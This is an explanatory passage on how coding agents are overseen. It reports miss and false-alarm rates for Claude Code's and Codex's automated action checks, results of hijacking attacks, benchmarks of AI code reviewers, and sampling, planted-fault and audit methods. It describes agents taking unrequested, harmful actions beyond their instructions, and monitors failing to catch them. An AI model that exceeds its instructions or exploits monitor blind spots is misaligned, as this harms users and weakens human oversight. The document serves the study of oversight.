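In Claude Code and Codex, a second model decides on many of the actions that once needed a person's approval. Claude Code's version, auto mode, lets the agent read files and edit the project freely. Most other actions go through a fast yes-or-no filter that is biased towards blocking. If the filter blocks an action, the model checks it again with step-by-step reasoning, and the second decision replaces the first. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

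Codex's version, Auto-review, relies on the sandbox first. A separate agent judges only requests to act outside the sandbox, and considers what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely harm. Both products give a reason when they refuse a request, so that the agent that made it can look for a safer way.

Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. In OpenAI's snapshot, Auto-review refused 7 of the 720 requests. The agent found another way in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3, so the user was interrupted 3 times instead of 720.

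Both companies have published how often their checks miss dangerous actions.

| Check | Test | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that went beyond instructions | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 artificial data leaks | 5.7% |
| Claude Code | Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, after Anthropic improved the check | 7% |
| Codex | Artificial cases of going beyond instructions | 9.7% |
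| Codex | Artificial cases of hidden instructions that try to hijack the agent | 0.7% |

Each company chose its own tests, so these figures can't be used to compare the two products. The artificial cases may also be easier or harder than those in ordinary use.

In Anthropic's results, fewer interruptions came with more missed dangerous actions. The fast filter alone missed 6.6% of the 52 real dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a pull request hasn't given it permission to overwrite the branch's history.

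Even a false alarm rate of 0.4% could bring fatigue back if people had to confirm every refusal. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 10,000 actions, a check with these error rates would block about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones. About five out of six refusals would be mistaken, and users would soon learn to overrule them. Sending most refusals back to the agent instead of the user avoids this problem.

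In Anthropic's earlier comparison of flagged sessions, 6.3% of those under manual approval involved serious unrequested harm, compared with 2.4% under auto mode. This suggests that the check also reduces harm in real use. But Anthropic sells the product, and people who approve each action by hand may do so because they work on riskier systems.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions from accounts that agreed to share data. If attempts that auto mode blocked also led to flags, they would have added harmless sessions to the auto mode group and lowered its percentage. Anthropic doesn't say whether this happened.

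A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs is more informative about OpenAI's check than about Anthropic's own. None of 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded even without it. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review, so the restrictions seem to have stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

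### AI code reviewers

Auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project, and Auto-review doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, so either could miss a security flaw in the shop's search box. Many teams also have an AI code reviewer read each pull request.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested such reviewers on 174 defects in open-source Python projects. Developers had later fixed each defect, and it was traced back to the pull request that introduced it. The best systems found about a third of the defects. Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, found only 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful in some way. A team that judges a reviewer by how useful its comments are could therefore badly overestimate how many defects it catches.

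The projects had merged all these pull requests, so any human review they received had failed to stop the defects. An AI reviewer that catches a third of them therefore adds a good deal, though the test doesn't show how many of the defects people normally catch it would find. The best two systems found 46% and 49% of the high-severity defects. They used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, which newer models have since outperformed.

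Newer models also miss many faults. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes that agents had made to Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests or a closer reading. Each model reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort.

| Model | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | At high effort |
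|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all nine settings, the reviewers rejected 41% of the wrong changes and about 9% of the correct ones. Reviews cost an average of about 9 cents with Opus and half a cent with Haiku.

However, the labels are open to dispute, because 32 of the 55 changes labeled wrong failed tests that may have checked for something the original request didn't require. Without those 32, the evidence no longer supports the claim that more effort helps. Most of the researchers work for a company whose product uses this kind of review, though they registered their plan for the Opus tests in advance.

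Shen and colleagues found that about 17% of the agent-written Django changes that pass the usual tests were wrong. If an AI reviewer with the average rates above checked those changes, about 11% of the ones it accepted would still be wrong. A person who then read the accepted changes would have fewer faults to find, but they would be the ones the model found hard to recognise.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people should stop inspecting code altogether. It claims that coding agents now serve every purpose of code review at least as well as people, and that human review offers no real assurance and can't keep up with the volume. The claim about volume fits the evidence from busy teams. But an AI reviewer that accepts 45% of wrong changes also offers poor assurance, and Shen and colleagues didn't test people on the same changes. A model was far better than Anthropic's 1,053 testers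 at spotting plainly dangerous commands, but these studies don't show whether people or models are better at judging finished code.

People and models may also notice different things. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), AI reviewers raised only about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised, and often commented on other aspects of the code. This is a reason to use both, if people still read the code after the model approves it. In *Agentic Code Review* (2026), the developer Osmani warns of "borrowed confidence", where people adopt a model's certainty although nobody has understood the change.

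An AI reviewer doesn't necessarily reduce people's work. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, followed maintainers of open-source projects after GitHub introduced its Copilot Reviewer. Maintainers who adopted it went on to handle about 10% more pull requests than those who hadn't, with about 14% more comments on each. People's pull requests merged somewhat faster with Copilot's review, but those from automated accounts merged more slowly. Most of these accounts ran simple scripts rather than AI agents, so the delay may not apply to agents' work.

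Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, examined agents' pull requests that had received comments but no formal approval or rejection. Projects merged 45.2% of those with comments only from AI tools, compared with 68.4% of those with comments only from people. People may simply ignore unpromising submissions, so the difference doesn't prove that the AI comments did any harm. But in 60.2% of the 98 abandoned pull requests with only AI comments, most of the comments were irrelevant, judging by a search for keywords related to problems such as crashes and security flaws. If most comments are irrelevant, developers may stop reading them, just as users stop reading approval prompts.

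### Who checks the checker?

Someone still has to check a model that misses so many faults, but rereading everything it approves would save no time. Instead, the team can give it a set of known faults, as Pereira and colleagues did, and count how many it misses. This test doesn't have to grow with the number of changes the agents make, but the team has to repeat it when the model or the type of work changes. It also covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to include.

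A second checker helps most if it misses different faults from the first. In Anthropic's experiment, 10.4% of the dangerous commands got past both the tester and the automated check. If their misses had been unrelated, 9.5% would have got past both, so they missed the same commands only slightly more often than by chance.

Models from the same family may overlap more, and Osmani warns that they can confidently agree on the same mistakes. He cites an engineer who ran four competing AI reviewers on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places they flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool. That supports using different tools, but the figures don't show how many of these places contained real faults, and tools that raise many false alarms will also rarely agree.

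### Reading a random sample

A person can also read a random sample of the changes, including those an automated reviewer approved. This takes much less time than reading everything, and the size of the sample determines what the team can learn.

Let *p* be the share of changes with a fault and *s* the chance that the reviewer notices a fault in a change that has one. The chance that a randomly chosen change contains a fault and the reviewer notices it is *ps*, so the chance of finding nothing in that change is 1 − *ps*. For *n* changes chosen at random from a large number, the chance of finding nothing at all is (1 − *ps*)*ⁿ*. The chance of finding at least one fault is therefore

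1 − (1 − *ps*)*ⁿ*.

To make this at least 95%, the team needs

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *ps*).

If 1% of changes are faulty and the reviewer never misses a fault, they must check 299 randomly chosen changes to have a 95% chance of catching at least one faulty change. If the reviewer notices only half of the faults, they must check 598.

| Share of changes with a fault | Reviewer notices every fault | Notices half | Notices a fifth |
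|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 149 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 14,978 |

Finding no faults in a sample is reassuring only if the team knows how good its reviewers are. A reviewer who reads 299 changes and finds no faults can rule out a fault rate of 1% or higher with 95% confidence if they notice every fault. If they notice half, they can rule out only a rate of about 2% or higher. If reviewers find faults, the team can estimate the true rate by dividing the observed rate by *s*, the share of faults the reviewers notice. For example, if a reviewer finds six faults in 300 changes, the estimated rate is 2% if they notice every fault and 4% if they notice half.

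Sampling suits large organisations better than small ones. Reviewing 299 changes at ten minutes each takes about 50 hours. The company that He and colleagues studied handled about 7,000 pull requests in an average month, so 299 would be around 4% of them. Bashi AI merged 263 changes in two weeks, so its three engineers would have to review every change for more than two weeks to reach 299.

Sampling will also probably miss a single rare disaster. Suppose one of 10,000 changes deletes customers' records. A random sample of 299 has a 3% chance of including that change, and a reviewer who notices half of all faults has a 1.5% chance of catching it. To have a 95% chance of catching it, even a perfect reviewer would have to read 9,500 changes. Sampling can show that agents often write careless code, but the shop still needs backups and restrictions on deletion to protect its database.

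Reviewers can improve their chances of catching mistakes by reading more of the risky changes. Osmani suggests deciding how closely to read a change by what happens if it breaks, how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. A login system would then get a careful review, while a small text correction would get a glance. The team should still choose some of the changes it reviews at random, because it may misjudge which ones are risky. The shop's faulty database command, for instance, looked routine.

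Reviewers who read fewer changes can spend more time on each, which should reduce fatigue caused by volume. But faults are no more common among the changes they read, so they may still come to expect to find none. If they can't recognise a certain kind of fault at all, *s* is zero for that kind, and they won't catch it however large the sample is.

### Testing reviewers with planted faults

A team can measure *s* directly by planting known faults in a safe copy of its work, mixing them with ordinary changes and counting how many the reviewers catch. Real bugs that the team has already fixed are good candidates, since invented ones may be too obvious. The team also has to count false alarms and remove every planted fault before release.

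A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of mistakes reviewers catch. The margin of error is about 22 percentage points if they catch 10 of 20 planted faults, and about 10 points if they catch 50 of 100. A team of three might need months to plant 100 faults without overwhelming its reviewers.

Planting faults might also improve reviewers' attention by making faults less rare. In the visual search experiment described earlier, people missed far fewer targets when targets were common. Code reviewers may not respond the same way, and planting enough faults to make them common would waste much of the reviewers' time. Reviewers might also start to treat every problem as a test and report it less urgently.

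Researchers have already used known faults in several experiments. Anthropic swapped dangerous commands into approval prompts, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues included wrong answers among the web tasks that people checked. Pereira and colleagues tested AI reviewers on faulty code, as did Shen and colleagues. None of these experiments followed people reviewing agents' code over months of normal work, when fatigue would matter most.

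### Limiting the size of changes

Osmani recommends telling agents to make commits small enough for a person to read, much like the changes Apache's developers reviewed. Limiting the size of changes would also help automated review, if Copilot is typical. Xu and colleagues found that the speed advantage of Copilot's reviews shrank as changes grew.

Many small changes can still take a lot of work to review. After maintainers adopted Copilot's reviews, the human-written pull requests they handled became smaller, with about 14% fewer added lines and 34% fewer files, but the number of pull requests rose. If an agent splits a 600-line change into ten parts, the reviewer must make ten decisions instead of one and may start approving the parts out of habit.

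Splitting a change can also hide faults that involve several of its parts. At the shop, the email looks fine on its own, and a reviewer would find the mistake only by asking where the recipient list came from. A better limit would keep each change small but complete enough to judge. Neither Osmani nor Xu and colleagues tested how a size limit affects the share of faults reviewers catch.

### Asking people to explain what they accepted

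Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test whether anyone understands the work. Independent auditors choose a substantial piece of research or software, which may include hundreds of commits, and call in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, those people explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. Between them, they must be able to explain every important part. They may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers.

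The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the organisation must pause any release that depends on the work until the team corrects the problem. After repeated failures, a unit can lose its permission to release anything and be forced to roll back earlier releases. Bodkin and colleagues want the process to protect individuals from punishment, so that people admit what they don't know.

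A laboratory would not need many audits to reveal a widespread problem. If a quarter of its projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one that fails. This assumes that auditors always notice a lack of understanding. If they notice it only half the time, the laboratory would need 35 audits for the same chance.

An audit could catch mistakes that a quick approval would miss. If an auditor asked the shop's employee which customers the database command selects, the employee might notice the missing condition while trying to answer. But someone can understand a program well and still overlook one faulty line. The audit also comes after people have accepted the work, when it may be too late to undo it.

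People who expect an audit might catch more mistakes than the audit itself does. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. Under their proposal for leading AI laboratories, auditors would give little notice and ask follow-up questions, because teams could learn to rehearse answers. The proposal has not yet been tried in the real world, and they suggest starting with a pilot in which a failure would not stop any release.
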